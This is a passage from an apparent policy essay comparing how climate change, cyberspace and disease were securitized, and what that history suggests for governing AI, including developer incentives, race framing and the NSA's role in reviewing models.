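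Soldiers soon became a more routine part of health policy. During the Zika outbreak of 2015–16, Brazil turned first to its armed forces, using 60% of them against the mosquitoes that carry the virus. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, health workers treating Ebola travelled with military and police escorts in an area where armed groups were fighting.

Wenham worries that mixing health with security can make health workers targets. For example, while searching for Osama bin Laden, the CIA organised a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan to collect his family's DNA. Taliban fighters later attacked polio vaccinators, and the soldiers guarding them became targets too. War would have endangered health workers anyway, but the CIA gave people a real reason to distrust vaccinators. If intelligence agencies run international tests of AI models, foreign developers could reasonably suspect them of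 spying.

### Has health become over-securitized?

Wenham argues that people now label far too many health problems as security threats. Her examples include mental health, counterfeit medicines, Brexit and salty school lunches. She fears that audiences will tire of such claims and ignore a warning about a catastrophic disease.

Youde, in *High Politics, Low Politics, and Global Health*, finds instead that attempts to securitize health rarely succeed. Wenham partly agrees, since she thinks that none of the newer issues on her list has gained security status, and her complaint is mainly that there are too many attempts to securitize. *From security to risk* (McInnes and Roemer-Mahler, 2017) describes a shift toward the language of risk for some diseases, much as other scholars did for climate change.

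COVID-19 tested Wenham's prediction within months of her article. Fatigue from earlier warnings doesn't seem to have stopped the public from responding. By April 2020 governments had closed borders, schools and businesses, and billions of people were following orders or advice to stay at home. But many governments had waited until March to act, after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Earlier false alarms might explain some of that delay, but so might the disruption that acting would cause and uncertainty about the virus.

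Emergency action also helped produce vaccines quickly. An army general helped run the American programme, which paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Regulators authorised the first ones before the end of the year. Rich countries then bought most of the early doses for themselves, which is close to what Elbe had feared for AIDS. Holst and van de Pas conclude in *The biomedical securitization of global health* that the pandemic moved the debate on global health further toward security and biomedical issues.

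### Where AI differs

The role of private developers makes AI more like cyberspace than like climate change or disease. In cyberspace, companies own most of the networks and know the most about them, so governments have asked them to share responsibility for defence. AI companies have an even stronger position because they also build the systems that people fear. An AI executive who warns about dangerous models often has a commercial interest in the source of the threat, which a virologist advising a government on Ebola does not.

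AI can also make its owner more powerful. Hatz finds that scholars compare AI with nuclear weapons partly because both can give a state strategic advantages, even though AI has far more uses. A disease such as Ebola offers no such advantage. Officials who accept that AI is a threat may therefore try to get the best AI first, rather than try to get rid of it as they would a virus. Cyberspace had the same problem on a smaller scale, as when the NSA kept a Windows flaw secret.

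Another important difference is that race framing gives AI a named rival, while climate change and most diseases had no enemy for a government to mobilise against. The European decision on wind and solar permits suggests that exceptional measures are easier to adopt when there is a hostile state, and the chip controls on China fit that pattern.

The older cases can still be useful despite these differences. Hatz argues that comparisons between even quite dissimilar technologies can warn people about what won't work, or give them ideas and vocabulary. Finding out why a policy wouldn't transfer to AI can itself be useful.

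### Three cases side by side

| | Climate | Cyberspace | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the move? | American writers and politicians around 1990; retired officers and Britain in 2007 | Computer experts, then officials, companies and journalists | The United States on AIDS; many governments on influenza and Ebola |
| Did the audience accept it? | Several Western governments did; the Security Council mostly did not | American officials did; NATO accepted only part of Estonia's case | The Security Council did on AIDS and Ebola; Indonesia rejected the terms on influenza |
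| Which measures followed? | New offices and military planning, but few emergency powers | New agencies, strategies and military hacking forces | Tests for peacekeepers, troops against Ebola, emergency powers against COVID-19 |
| Did they help? | They did little to cut emissions | They improved some defences, but secret flaws put other computers at risk | Troops and vaccines helped, though often late or unequally |

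The choice of cases affects the conclusion. Studying terrorism, illegal drugs and migration instead would have made securitization look much more powerful and dangerous, since governments responded to them with wars, mass imprisonment and detention camps. Climate, cyberspace and disease are well studied partly because scholars wanted to know whether a theory about war applied to other problems. Sears's ten cases, which include global warming, have a similar weakness.

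Three cases also can't show which difference matters most. Cyberspace had human enemies, threats that could strike within seconds, and tools that armies wanted for themselves. Climate change had none of these, so any of the three could explain why cyberspace got military commands while climate change got planning documents.

The cases are also partly connected. Wenham suggests that governments treated Zika as a security matter partly because they had just done so with Ebola. The NSA, which helped to shape cyber security, now helps to decide which AI models the American government reviews. AI may resemble cyberspace partly because the NSA is involved in both.

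A fairer study would begin with a long list of technologies and dangers that governments could have treated as security threats, including those they left to ordinary regulators, such as genetically modified crops. Before looking at how each case turned out, researchers would record who warned of a threat and who accepted the warning.
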